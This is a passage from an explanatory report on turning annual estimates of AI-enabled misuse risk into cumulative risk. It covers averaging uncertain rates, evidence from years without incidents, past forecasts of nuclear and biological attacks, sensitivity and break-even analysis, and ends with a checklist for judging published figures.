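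The evidence covers far less than 30 years. The measured release lags come from 2025 and 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked only about 2028. An estimator who needs a 30-year figure should state the assumption beside it, for example "24% if the hazard stays at its year-10 level".

### Limits stated per year

Some industries set limits on risk per unit of time. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives two examples. In aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Over 40 years, those nuclear limits add up to 0.4% and 0.004%. Developers of the most advanced AI mostly use capability thresholds instead, which require safeguards once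 a model reaches a certain level of capability.

An annual limit that sounds strict can allow a substantial cumulative risk. A tolerated risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 3% over 30 years and 9.5% over a century. To keep the 30-year risk below 1%, the annual risk would have to average no more than about 0.03%.

A risk limit's unit of exposure matters as much as its number. At the aviation limit, a billion flight-hours would produce one expected failure, however many years the flying took, so more flying would mean more expected failures. A limit per capable actor would have the same weakness, because the total risk could grow with the number of capable actors.

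The AI Futures Project suggests, as an example, that each company's operations should carry less than a 1% existential risk per month. This figure comes from a target of about 40% for the whole takeoff, which is a hazard of 0.95% per company per month when spread evenly over three companies and 18 months. Over 30 months, a 1% monthly limit would allow a total risk of nearly 60%. The group calls its threshold "enormously high" and contrasts it with the aviation limit of one in a billion per hour. For an aircraft flying continuously, that limit is about 1 in 1.4 million per month, so the AI threshold is about 14,000 times as high. Comparing the two figures without converting them to the same period would give a factor of ten million.

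A ceiling on the hazard limits the total risk only loosely, because the actual hazard may be far below the ceiling most of the time. Gan's ceiling of 0.0492 per month would allow a 77% risk over 30 months, but the simulated risk under one policy that stays within it is 8% or less. In simulations where safety research was a quarter as productive as assumed, the ceiling raised the probability of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, because it slowed development so much that a lower hazard lasted far longer. Gan notes that a budget for cumulative hazard would limit the total directly. For misuse, either kind of limit would have to work through release decisions and defences, since a developer can't slow down people who already have the weights.

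*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, a July 2026 proposal for common minimum thresholds across AI companies, measures misuse as the expected harm that AI adds per year. Like Murray and colleagues' scenarios, it bases this measure on attempts, success rates and damage. In its calculation, public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year in cyber harm. Most of the inputs are the researchers' own illustrative values, and the calculation leaves out defenders' use of AI.

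The proposal compares that sum with $1 billion, the damage at which a single incident counts as catastrophic under California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI. The researchers acknowledge that a total across many incidents is different from the damage of one, and use $1 billion only as a rough reference. About 73% of their total comes from the simplest kinds of attack, such as phishing and common malware, which cause many small losses.

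Converting annual expected harm into a cumulative risk requires knowing how the harm is distributed. A guaranteed loss of $1 billion every year and a 1% annual chance of losing $100 billion both give an expected loss of $10 billion over a decade. The chance of a $100 billion loss in that decade is zero in the first case and 9.6% in the second.

The cyber threshold would require stronger safeguards once a model completes a whole 32-step simulated attack within a fixed computing budget. The dollar estimate of harm is not part of that test, but it indicates how strong the safeguards would need to be. To bring the added harm below $1 billion a year, they would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. That calculation covers one year and one model. If an open-weight model matched the restricted one after six months, much of the protection could be gone before the end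 of the first year.

The proposal does not yet set a usable threshold for biological misuse. No available test is both good enough and able to cover the whole process, and there are almost no recorded attacks to estimate the number of attempts from. It therefore gives no annual figure for biological misuse that an estimator could add up over a decade.

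## Handling uncertainty about the annual rate

Plausible values for the annual rate of serious AI misuse can differ by a factor of nearly a hundred. Righetti's 90% range for the rate with AI's help runs from 0.15% to about 13% a year. To get the chance of at least one event in a decade from such a range, an estimator has to calculate the ten-year risk for each rate and then average the results. Averaging the rates before calculating the ten-year risk gives the wrong figure.

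### Averaging risks instead of rates

Suppose the annual rate stays the same every year and is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. The ten-year risk is 1.0% at the low rate and 65.1% at the high one, so the overall ten-year risk is the average of the two, 33.1%. Statisticians call this kind of weighted average a mixture.

The ordinary mean of the two rates, 0.1% and 10% a year, is 5.05% a year, which gives a ten-year risk of 40.4%. Their geometric mean, √(0.001 × 0.1), is 1% a year, which is halfway between them on a logarithmic scale and gives a ten-year risk of 9.6%.

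| Window | From the geometric mean (1%) | From the mean (5.05%) | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.0% | 5.05% | 5.05% |
| 10 years | 9.6% | 40.4% | 33.1% |
| 30 years | 26.0% | 78.9% | 49.4% |
| 100 years | 63.4% | 99.4% | 54.8% |

The mean rate overstates the risk for any window longer than a year. If the rate is 10%, a decade will often contain two or more years with an event, and the later ones don't raise the chance of at least one. The mean rate spreads the expected events evenly over both possibilities, so fewer of them overlap. In symbols, if q is the annual probability and T is the number of years,

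mean of (1 − q)^T ≥ (1 − mean of q)^T

The left side is the true chance of getting through the window, and the right side is the chance calculated from the mean rate. Jensen's inequality applies because (1 − q)^T, plotted against q, curves upwards when T is more than 1. A straight line between two points on such a curve lies above it, so the average of two survival chances is higher than the survival chance at the average rate. When T is 1, the plot is a straight line and the two sides are equal.

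The geometric mean can err in either direction. In this example, it understates the cumulative risk for about 76 years. After that it overstates the risk, because there is a 50% chance that the annual rate is only 0.1%, and at that rate even a century would probably pass without an event.

The three figures have different uses. The mixture is the chance of at least one event in the window. The mean rate is the chance of an event next year. Ten times the mean rate is the expected number of years with an event in a decade, which is useful for harms that can recur. The geometric mean is a fair central guess for someone unsure of the rate's order of magnitude, but it isn't a probability of anything here, because the true rate is never 1%.

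The mean rate would also give the right ten-year risk if a new coin toss set the rate every year. A simulation that draws a fresh rate for each year will therefore wrongly return 40.4% when the estimator meant that the rate is fixed but unknown. To get 33.1%, it has to draw one rate per run and use it for all ten years.

The gaps are smaller when the extremes get less weight. Suppose the hazard rate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on 0.01 per year, with a 90% chance of lying between 0.001 and 0.1. The ten-year risk is then 17%, compared with 9.5% using the median hazard rate and 23% using the mean.

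In the running example, the fast curve (midpoint at year 2, steepness 2) gives about eight years of exposure and a ten-year risk of 7.7%. If the peak hazard is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.1, instead of a known 0.01, the risk is 28%. Nearly all of the rise comes from the higher mean. If the two equally likely values are 0.001 and 0.019, the mean is still 0.01 and the risk is 7.4%. The estimated risk therefore depends heavily on whether a published "1% a year" is a median or a mean. Surveys usually publish medians, and when opinion is spread over several orders of magnitude, the mean can be several times higher.

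### Two kinds of spread in the per-actor rate

Sotos considers replacing the single per-actor rate with a probability distribution, and argues that any spread around the mean would lower the chance of survival, "because of the positive exponent" in the formula, so a calculation from the mean alone would give the best case. This argument holds when the spread represents differences between actors, but not when it represents uncertainty about a rate they all share.

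Two actors are enough to show it. In each row of the table, the average rate is 10% a year.

| Rates of the two actors | Chance of a year without an event |
|---|---|
| Both 10% | 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% |
| One 0%, the other 20% | 1 × 0.8 = 80% |
| Both 0% or both 20%, with even odds | (1 + 0.64)/2 = 82% |

In the second row, the estimator knows that the actors differ. Survival is the product of their separate chances, so it depends on the geometric mean of those chances. The geometric mean of 1 and 0.8 is 0.894, below their ordinary mean of 0.9. A geometric mean is never higher than the ordinary mean of the same numbers, so differences between actors can only lower survival.

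In the third row, the actors are alike but nobody knows how dangerous they are, so the estimator averages two whole outcomes. Sotos's exponent, the number of actor-years, makes the curve bend upwards when it is greater than 1, and by Jensen's inequality the averaging then raises the result. In this case, the reason Sotos gives supports the opposite conclusion.

Sotos gives the example of a single entity certain to act, such as somebody who acquires the skills in order to end civilisation. This case belongs with the second row. If 1,000 actors each have an annual rate of 0.001, the chance of getting through the year is 37%. If one actor is certain to act and the others never do, the average rate is still 0.001, but the chance of getting through the year is zero.

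Differences this extreme matter, but when annual rates are near one in a million, the loss from variation between people alone is negligible because small hazards add together. A few determined people matter mainly because they raise the average, as does the billionaire with a 15% annual rate in Sotos's later paper.

Shared uncertainty can have a large effect even when every individual rate is tiny. Suppose 100,000 actors have a common rate that is equally likely to be one in 100 million or one in a million per year. The total hazard is either 0.001 or 0.1 per year. The median wait for the event is about 34 years, but calculating it from the mean rate gives about 14 years. A simulation can include both differences between groups and shared uncertainty by giving each group its own rate and drawing any error common to all the rates once per run.

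### What quiet years show

Each year without an event is evidence for the lower rate. By Bayes' theorem, it multiplies the odds on the high rate by the probability of no event at the high rate divided by the probability of no event at the low rate. With rates of 10% and 0.1%, this factor is 0.9/0.999, or about 0.90.

After ten quiet years, odds of 1 to 1 have become 0.35 to 1, so the probability of the high rate has dropped from 50% to 26%. The expected risk for the following year is 0.26 × 10% + 0.74 × 0.1%, or 2.7%, down from 5.05%. The risk for the following decade is 17.7%, down from 33.1%.

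The mixture already allows for this learning. Its annual risk, given that nothing has happened yet, falls from 5.05% in the first year to 2.9% in the tenth, and combining the ten figures gives 33.1% again. An estimator should therefore lower the forecast only for years that have already passed without an event.

An event would be far more informative than a quiet year. An event in the first year would raise the probability of the high rate from 50% to 99%, while it would take about 28 quiet years to lower it from 50% to 5%. Quiet years are even weaker evidence when both candidate rates are low. If the choice is between 0.1% and 1% a year, ten quiet years lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 48%, so they are almost no evidence against the running example's peak hazard.

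All these updates assume a constant rate throughout the quiet years. The rate changes while a capability is spreading, so counting calendar years gives the early ones too much weight.

### Counting evidence in actor-years

Counting actor-years corrects for the size of the pool. At a per-actor rate of p, the chance of no events in n actor-years is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that the record does not rule out at the 95% level:

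p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is 2.996. Any rate above the limit would have produced at least one event more than 95% of the time. The chance that the true rate is below the limit also depends on what the estimator believed beforehand, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

Suppose 1,000 specialists have had a capability for ten years and nobody has misused it. Zero events in 10,000 actor-years puts an upper limit of about 3 in 10,000 per year on the per-actor rate. If AI then extends the capability to 100,000 people, the same limit allows up to about 30 events a year. The true number may be far from 30, but ten years without misuse isn't enough evidence to rule 30 out.

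In a pool of that size, the running example's peak hazard of 0.01 per year would mean an annual per-actor rate of one in 10 million. Ruling out anything higher would require 30 million actor-years without an incident. That would take 30,000 years with the 1,000 specialists and 300 years with the full pool.

For the same reason, quiet years during the spread are only weak evidence of a low peak hazard. On the fast curve, the first three years amount to only about one year of full exposure, so if they pass without an event, the peak hazard could still be as high as 2.9 per year. Ten quiet years would lower that upper limit to 0.37 per year.

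Righetti uses a count of this kind to estimate how many people would attempt to start an epidemic. A database of attacks with unconventional weapons lists 13 people or groups who pursued biological agents between 1993 and 2024, and about half of them apparently had a science or engineering degree. Righetti also draws on Rose Hadshar, who built a database and found about two comparable cases in which a science or engineering graduate might have switched to an epidemic agent. Righetti uses two cases in about 200 million person-years, a rate of 0.01 per million person-years. For comparison, the rate at which Americans plot to assassinate a US president is just under 0.1 per million, based on about 32 publicly listed plots in 400 million person-years.

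Even if the two cases were certain and the record complete, chance alone would allow a true rate of up to about 0.03 per million at the 95% level. The rate is also per graduate, and nearly all of those 200 million person-years belong to graduates who could not have made a virus, so applying it to capable actors assumes that ability and willingness are unrelated. The rate may also change over time. Righetti notes that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s.

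### Two forecasts whose windows have closed

Some forecasters estimated the probability of catastrophic attacks over periods that have now ended. In *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, Lugar (2005) asked experts how likely four kinds of attack were within five and ten years. The questions differed considerably in what would count as an attack. Lugar, who then chaired the US Senate's foreign relations committee, sent 132 questionnaires and received 85 replies.

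| Attack | What had to happen | Ten-year mean | Ten-year median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | An attack with a nuclear explosion, by anybody, anywhere in the world | 29.2% | 20% |
| Biological | A major terrorist attack with numerous fatalities | 32.6% | 20% |
| Chemical | A major terrorist attack with numerous fatalities | 30.5% | 15% |
| Radiological | A terrorist "dirty bomb" that affects a major portion of a city | 39.8% | 40% |

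The nuclear question is the only one with a clear test. The others set no threshold for "numerous" deaths or a "major portion" of a city. A sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people in 2013, but the chemical question excludes it if the Syrian government was responsible, as Western governments concluded. In 2007, insurgents in Iraq set off truck bombs carrying chlorine. The blasts caused most of the deaths, so whether these attacks count depends on how one treats blast deaths.

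Lugar also put the combined risk of any such attack at up to 50% over five years and 70% over ten. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, could not reproduce either number from the published averages or medians. Treating the four kinds of attack as independent and combining their medians gives 48% and 67%, close to Lugar's figures. But Lugar warns that this calculation is invalid because the risks are not independent.

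The record since 2005 is too weak to support Booker and colleagues' conclusion that the experts predicted poorly. They count none of the four attacks as having happened, but if the average nuclear forecast of 29.2% was right, there was still a 71% chance of a decade without a nuclear attack. Somebody who began with even odds between that forecast and a risk of 1% should now give the 29.2% forecast a probability of 42%. The record rules out only the forecasts of the four respondents who said a nuclear attack was certain.

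In one of their tests, Booker and colleagues treat an answer of 0% as correct because no attack occurred. By that standard, a forecaster who gives a die a one-in-six chance of landing on six is wrong whenever it lands on another number. Their illustrative Bayesian update is more reasonable. It treats the spread of the experts' answers as uncertainty about the true risk, and the absence of attacks lowers the average for ten years by about a fifth, from 29.2% to 23.2%. They caution that the survey is a poor basis for such a calculation.

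The blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) made a similar mistake. Four quiet years into the five-year forecasts, it suggested that 2010 would have to be gruesome for them to be valid. But the highest of the five-year averages, 27.1% for a dirty bomb, left a 73% chance of no such attack.

Booker and colleagues also think the experts' ten-year estimates were too low to be consistent with their five-year ones. For a dirty bomb, compounding the average five-year answer over two periods gives 47%, but the average ten-year answer was only 40%. The mean shortfall across the four kinds of attack is about four percentage points. Jensen's inequality implies a shortfall even if every expert was consistent, because compounding the average of differing answers gives a higher figure than compounding each answer and then averaging. Over two periods, the difference equals the variance of the five-year answers. A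 standard deviation of 20 percentage points would produce a gap of four points, and answers to each five-year question ranged from zero to at least 80%.

Booker and colleagues found 94 documents quoting the survey's figures, of which only 14 mentioned how widely the answers varied. An unusually large number of answers fell between 50% and 59%. Some of these respondents may have meant "I don't know", which would pull the averages up. Lugar had said that the survey was "not meant to be a scientific poll".

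*A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, 2006) reached 29% over ten years by a different method. It counts only nuclear explosions set off by terrorists, a narrower event than Lugar's. In its worked example, two groups each have a 30% chance per year of trying to acquire a bomb or its materials, for an average of 0.6 attempts a year. Each attempt has a 20% chance of acquiring them, then a 40% chance of producing a working bomb, then a 70% chance of delivering and detonating it. Multiplying these gives a 5.6% chance of success per attempt, or about 3.4% a year.

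Bunn says the match with Lugar's average is a coincidence, so it shouldn't count as confirmation, particularly as the two figures describe different events. Halving both the chance of acquisition and the chance of making a working bomb lowers the result to 0.8% a year and 8% over ten years. Other informed estimates at the time ran from 1% to 50%. Bunn did not run a simulation over the range of possible inputs, arguing that nobody knew the shape of their distributions. The 29% is therefore the risk under one set of assumptions, not an average across the possible inputs.

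No terrorist has set off a nuclear bomb since Bunn's paper was published. If someone began with even odds between Bunn's two sets of inputs, the first decade without an attack would lower the probability of the higher set to 44%, and the second would lower it to 37%. It would take about 87 years without an attack to rule out a constant rate of 3.4% a year at the 95% level.

*Rare Events* (2009), by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, concludes that nobody can validate a predictive model of an event that has never happened. It recommends testing smaller pieces of the problem, and notes that other fields estimate the chance of large, rare events from small, common ones.

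Attempts are the one part of Bunn's model common enough to check. At 0.6 attempts a year, the chance of a decade with no attempts is only 0.2%, whereas the chance of a decade with no explosion is 71%. Bunn counts three to six known attempts in the previous fifteen years and estimates that, if there were no others, each group had a 10% to 20% chance of making an attempt in a given year. The example uses 30% to allow for undetected attempts. At the lower rates, the ten-year risk would be 11% to 21% instead of 29%. Better records of attempts could narrow that range, but they would not test the 5.6% chance that an attempt ends in an explosion.

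## Testing which assumption drives the result

In the running example, the capability spreads at year 2, and defences that block 80% of the hazard arrive at year 5. With a peak hazard of 0.01 per year, the ten-year risk is 3.9%. The three undefended years count in full and the five defended years count for a fifth each, so the decade equals four years at the peak hazard. For an annual probability q at the peak, the ten-year risk is 1 − (1 − q)^4.

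Each of these inputs is uncertain or open to choice. *Sensitivity analysis* is the study of how much each one contributes to the uncertainty in the result.

### Changing one input at a time

The simplest test moves one input to the ends of a plausible range and leaves the others at their baseline values.

| Input | Baseline | Range tested | Cumulative risk | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual probability at the peak | 1% | 0.15% to 13% | 0.6% to 43% | 42 points |
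| Defence lag | 3 years | 1 to 6 years | 2.4% to 6.2% | 3.8 points |
| Share blocked | 80% | 95% to 50% | 3.2% to 5.4% | 2.2 points |
| Window | 10 years | 5 to 25 years | 3.0% to 6.8% | 3.8 points |

The annual probability matters most by a wide margin, but mainly because Righetti's range for it is so wide. If researchers could narrow that range to between 0.6% and 1.6%, the ten-year risk would run from 2.4% to 6.2%, the same range that varying the defence lag produces.

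The order of the other inputs depends just as much on the ranges chosen. The share blocked comes last when it ranges from 50% to 95%. Starting the range at zero, to allow for the possibility that the defences don't work at all, gives risks of 3.2% to 7.7% and moves the share blocked to second place. A fair ranking needs ranges that are equally likely to contain the true value. Righetti's is a 90% range, but the ranges for the lag and the share blocked are round numbers with no stated probability.

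Unlike the other assumptions, the time window is chosen by whoever makes the estimate. Research won't narrow it, so it doesn't belong in a ranking of uncertainties. Varying it does show how far apart two figures can be when only their windows differ.

The ranking also depends on how the estimator groups the inputs, because the annual probability is itself a product of several quantities. Righetti attributes much of the uncertainty in the baseline estimate to one of them, the chance that somebody with a doctorate in laboratory biology makes an attempt. Its 90% range runs from 0.03 to 3 per million people a year, a factor of 100. The chance that an attempt leads to an epidemic ranges only from 10% to 40%, a factor of four. Better evidence about how often such people make attempts would narrow the final estimate far more than better evidence about how often attempts lead to epidemics.

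Murray and colleagues measured how much the distribution of total risk in their cyberattack scenarios would change if one factor were known. The change was about the same for each of the four factors in their model, so anyone who wanted a much narrower range for cyber risk would have to improve several inputs.

Their ranking omits the defence lag because they did not model how defenders might respond. They expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, and they acknowledge the omission as a limitation. A test of this kind always makes a fixed or missing input look unimportant. The table above has the same weakness, since every row assumes a single capability level and independent actors.

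### Defence on a fixed date or after a fixed lag

The table has no row for the date when the capability spreads, because the effect of changing it depends on whether the defences arrive on a fixed date or a fixed time after the spread, as in the earlier comparison of the fast and slow curves. In the baseline case, a fixed date of year 5 and a fixed lag of three years give the same result.

| Capability spreads at | Risk with defences at year 5 | Risk with defences three years after the spread |
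|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| Year 2 | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Year 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| Year 6 | 0.8% | 3.1% |

Delaying the spread from year 1 to year 6 removes more than four-fifths of the risk if the defence date is fixed, but less than a quarter if the defences follow the spread by a fixed lag. In a table that varies one input at a time, the spread date would rank second in the first case and last in the second. Both tests would be correct, but a reader could not tell which one the estimator had run unless the table showed whether the defence date or the lag was held fixed.

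With a fixed defence date, each year of delay in the capability's spread removes a year of undefended hazard, which is 0.01. With a fixed lag, the undefended period always lasts three years, so a year of delay removes only a year of residual hazard from the end of the window, which is 0.002. Delay is therefore worth five times as much with a fixed defence date, but only until the defences arrive before the capability spreads. Delaying the spread from year 5 to year 6 saves only 0.002 in either case.

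Anyone who argues that slower diffusion improves safety therefore has to specify which kind of defence they are relying on. Some defences arrive on a schedule that doesn't depend on how fast the capability spreads. A hospital replaces its old equipment when the budget allows, and a law requiring companies to screen DNA orders takes effect on the date it sets.

Other defences start only when the threat is visible. Developers can't fix a flaw until somebody finds it, and a legislature may not act until there has been a serious incident. Lowering the risk permanently in these cases requires shortening the lag between threat and defence, for example by paying for faster installation of fixes or by agreeing in advance how to respond if a test shows a dangerous capability.

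Many defences fall between these cases. If each year of delay in the spread pushes the defence date back by half a year, it lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.006, as long as the defences still come after the spread. This is 60% of the benefit with a fixed defence date.

A developer can also make the release wait for the defences. Commey recommends tying a defender-first release to milestones, such as tested patches and protected systems, instead of a number of months. Defenders given a fixed period may not use it. Waiting for milestones can keep the capability from people who could gain it only through that release until defences are ready. It does not stop adversaries who find a substitute in the meantime, and if defenders are slow, it could keep the model from other useful work for years.

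### Changing all the inputs together

Testing one input at a time also misses combinations of extreme values. The ten-year risk is 62% with an annual probability of 13%, a six-year lag and only half the hazard blocked. It is 0.2% with an annual probability of 0.15%, a one-year lag and 95% of the hazard blocked. The ten-year results in the first table ranged from 0.6% to 43%.

*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) uses geometry to show how much an analysis misses when it changes only one input at a time. If three inputs each have a range, every combination of their values is a point in a cube. Starting from the centre, these tests can reach the middle of each face but never a corner, so all the tested points lie within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube. That sphere fills about half of the cube. With ten inputs, the equivalent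 sphere fills only 0.25% of the space, and the tests explore none of the rest.

That figure overstates the practical problem if most of the unexplored combinations are very unlikely. If three independent inputs each have a 5% chance of being worse than the top of their range, the chance that all three are worse is 1 in 8,000. But inputs are often related. Defences against an attack that is hard to block may also take a long time to develop, so a long lag and a low share blocked would tend to occur together.

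Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 2012 to 2017 and found that about a third used one-at-a-time sensitivity tests. Such tests are adequate for a linear model, in which the effect of one input does not depend on the others, but fewer than one in ten of the papers clearly used a linear model. The tests remain popular partly because they are easy to interpret, since any change in the result must come from the one input that was varied.

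*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) describes testing values across an assumption's whole range and plotting the results, which can reveal more than testing only the end points. For example, if defences are fixed at year 5, a plot of the risk against the spread date would show a sharp bend at year 5. Testing only years 1 and 6 would not show this bend.

*Joint sampling* varies all the inputs at once. The estimator gives each input a probability distribution, draws a value from each, calculates the risk and repeats this thousands of times. If some inputs tend to move together, the draws should reflect that. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the estimate is, and Saltelli and colleagues call the study of this spread uncertainty analysis. Sensitivity analysis then works out how much of the spread comes from each input.

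The most widely used way to divide it is with Sobol' indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol'. An input's first-order index is the fraction by which the variance of the result would fall, on average, if the input's true value became known:

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Here Y is the result and xᵢ is the input. The numerator is the variance, as xᵢ changes, of the result averaged over the other inputs. An input also has a total index, which adds its interactions with other inputs. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) describes the total index as a single-number summary of an input's contribution.

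In the running example, suppose the peak hazard follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a 90% range corresponding to annual probabilities of 0.15% to 13%. Suppose also that the defence lag is uniformly distributed between one and six years, the share blocked is uniformly distributed between 50% and 95%, and all three inputs are independent. The peak hazard then accounts for about 96% of the variance in the logarithm of the cumulative hazard. If the peak hazard's 90% range were only 0.006 to 0.016, it would account for about half.

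If the peak hazard were known exactly, the defence lag would account for just over two-thirds of the remaining variance and the share blocked for about a quarter. The rest, less than a tenth, would come from their interaction, because a year's delay matters more when the defence is strong. Both inputs' total indices include this interaction, so they sum to more than 100%.

Commey's results show that findings from joint sampling still depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Commey compares four policies for releasing a model: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. Commey tests 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, spread evenly through their ranges, and records which policy gives the highest social welfare for each combination.

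Early access for defenders comes out best at the paper's baseline values, but open weights with safeguards come out best more often when the inputs vary. They rank first in 43.6% of the 2,048 combinations, compared with 31.3% for early access, 18.3% for controlled access and 6.8% for minimal restrictions.

Commey then repeated the exercise with narrower and wider ranges for every input. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of cases with the narrow ranges and 32.3% with the wide ones. The share for minimal restrictions rose from 0.5% to 10.6%. Open weights with safeguards were still best most often with the wide ranges, but only by about one percentage point over controlled access.

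Commey warns that these shares are not probabilities. The 43.6% is a share of the combinations in a space whose boundaries Commey chose, and nobody has shown that those combinations are equally likely to describe the real world. It therefore does not mean that open weights with safeguards have a 43.6% chance of being the best policy. The calculation also gives narrow and clear wins equal weight, although 6.9% of the combinations were close to a tie.

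The design is more informative about which inputs change the ranking. Controlled access comes out best in 25.3% of cases in the quarter with the slowest adversaries, but in only 12.9% in the quarter with the fastest. Its share rises from 2.5% in the quarter with the least opportunistic misuse to 38.2% in the quarter with the most. So in this design, the case for control depends more on how many casual attackers a release would enable than on how quickly sophisticated ones find a substitute. This finding is limited to the inputs that Commey varied, which did not include, for example, the discount rate.

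### Finding the value that would change the decision

A decision-maker may not need a precise estimate. *Break-even analysis* calculates the value of an uncertain input at which the best choice would change.

Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, used it to assess measures against a repeat of the attacks of 11 September 2001. The net benefit of a measure is

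attack probability × loss from an attack × reduction in risk − cost of the measure

Setting this to zero gives the break-even probability:

attack probability = cost / (loss × reduction in risk)

The calculation now gives a probability of attacks that would succeed without the measure. The decision-maker then judges, with expert advice, whether the true probability is higher.

One of the measures was a light barrier that blocks the way to the cockpit when its door opens during a flight. Fitting it to all US airliners would cost $13.5 million a year, which would be worthwhile if the annual attack probability exceeded 0.5%, or one attack in 200 years. A programme that allows pilots to carry firearms would be worth its cost only if the probability exceeded 2%. Air marshals, at $1.2 billion a year, would be worth it only if there were more than two attacks every year. The barrier is therefore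 a much better buy than the marshals, even if the attack probability isn't known precisely.

Break-even analysis suits problems where one input is much harder to estimate than the rest. RAND applied it to a rule on travel documents at US land borders because the data and methods for estimating the benefits of security rules were inadequate. *Uneasy Case for Breakeven Analysis*, a law review article, notes that the White House budget office strongly recommends that agencies report break-even values.

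In the running example, suppose a $5 billion programme would bring the defences forward from year 5 to year 3, and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. Ignoring discounting, the programme pays for itself if the peak hazard is above about 0.3% a year. Righetti's central estimate (1.05%) and the reviewers' (0.6%) are both well above that. If the programme cost $50 billion, the threshold would be about 3.5% a year, which is above both central estimates but still inside Righetti's range. The $5 billion programme is therefore a fairly safe choice despite the uncertainty, but the $50 billion one pays for itself only if the annual probability is near the top of its range.

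A government could also base its decision on a limit for cumulative risk. If the limit is 5% over ten years, the baseline of 3.9% meets it. The risk would exceed the limit if the annual probability were above 1.3%, the defence lag were longer than 4.4 years or the share blocked were below 57%. All three values are within the ranges in the first table, so the risk could exceed 5% even though the baseline estimate is lower.

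The defence lag can affect this decision only if the annual probability is between about 0.6% and about 3.2%. Below that range, the risk stays under 5% even without new defences. Above it, the risk exceeds 5% even when the defences are ready before the capability spreads, because they block only 80% of the hazard. The government would then need more effective defences.

Break-even analysis can also be combined with joint sampling, so that the threshold accounts for uncertainty in the other inputs. In an earlier study of full-body scanners at airports, Stewart and Mueller sampled the uncertain losses and reductions in risk, then calculated the attack rate needed for the scanners to be worth their cost. For 90% certainty, there would have to be more than 1.6 to 3.3 attacks a year, depending on the probability model.

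The threshold speed of adversary substitution in Commey's simplified model is a break-even value too. Open release becomes better than control above the rate

λ* = ρθ / (1 − θ)

where ρ is the discount rate. To find θ, take the net loss from an open release if those adversaries had no other route to the capability, and divide it by the total harm they would do with permanent access. With a discount rate of 0.35 per year and θ at 0.75, the threshold is 1.05 per year, an average wait of about 11 months. If θ is 1 or more, no threshold exists.

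A break-even value is of little use unless we can tell whether the true value is above or below it. The absence of past catastrophes rarely settles this. On the fast curve, for example, ten years without a catastrophe give an upper limit of 0.37 per year, which is more than 100 times the break-even value for the $5 billion programme. The judgement then rests on expert estimates and on the record of attempts and smaller attacks.

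### A checklist for published figures

These questions cover the errors most likely to change a cumulative figure:

1. Which event does the figure describe, and is it the total risk or only the part that AI adds? Applying a reduction in added risk to the total would have left only a third of the risk that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected to remain.
2. Do the number of actors and the rate per actor refer to the same people? Multiplying everyone who is capable by the rate for active attackers can overstate the hazard by orders of magnitude.
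3. Does the annual figure describe today or the time when the capability has fully spread? Applying a peak hazard of 0.01 to every year gives a ten-year risk of 9.5%, compared with 3.0% on the slow curve.
4. What is the evidence for the speed of spread? Mistaking the release lag for the midpoint raised the estimate from 3.0% to 8.6%.
5. Does the defence date mark the day when people have protection, and would it move if the spread slowed? Allowing two more years to replace old software raised the risk from 3.9% to 5.4%.
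6. Do the figures under comparison cover the same years and conditions? Dividing by the length of the window made two forecasts of AI takeover look 250 times apart instead of about five.
7. Is the annual figure a median or a mean, and did the estimator average the rates or the resulting risks? With rates of 0.1% and 10% equally likely, averaging the rates first gives 40.4% over ten years instead of 33.1%.
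8. Who chose the ranges in the sensitivity test, and which inputs stayed fixed? Starting the range for the share blocked at zero instead of 50% moved that input from last place to second.
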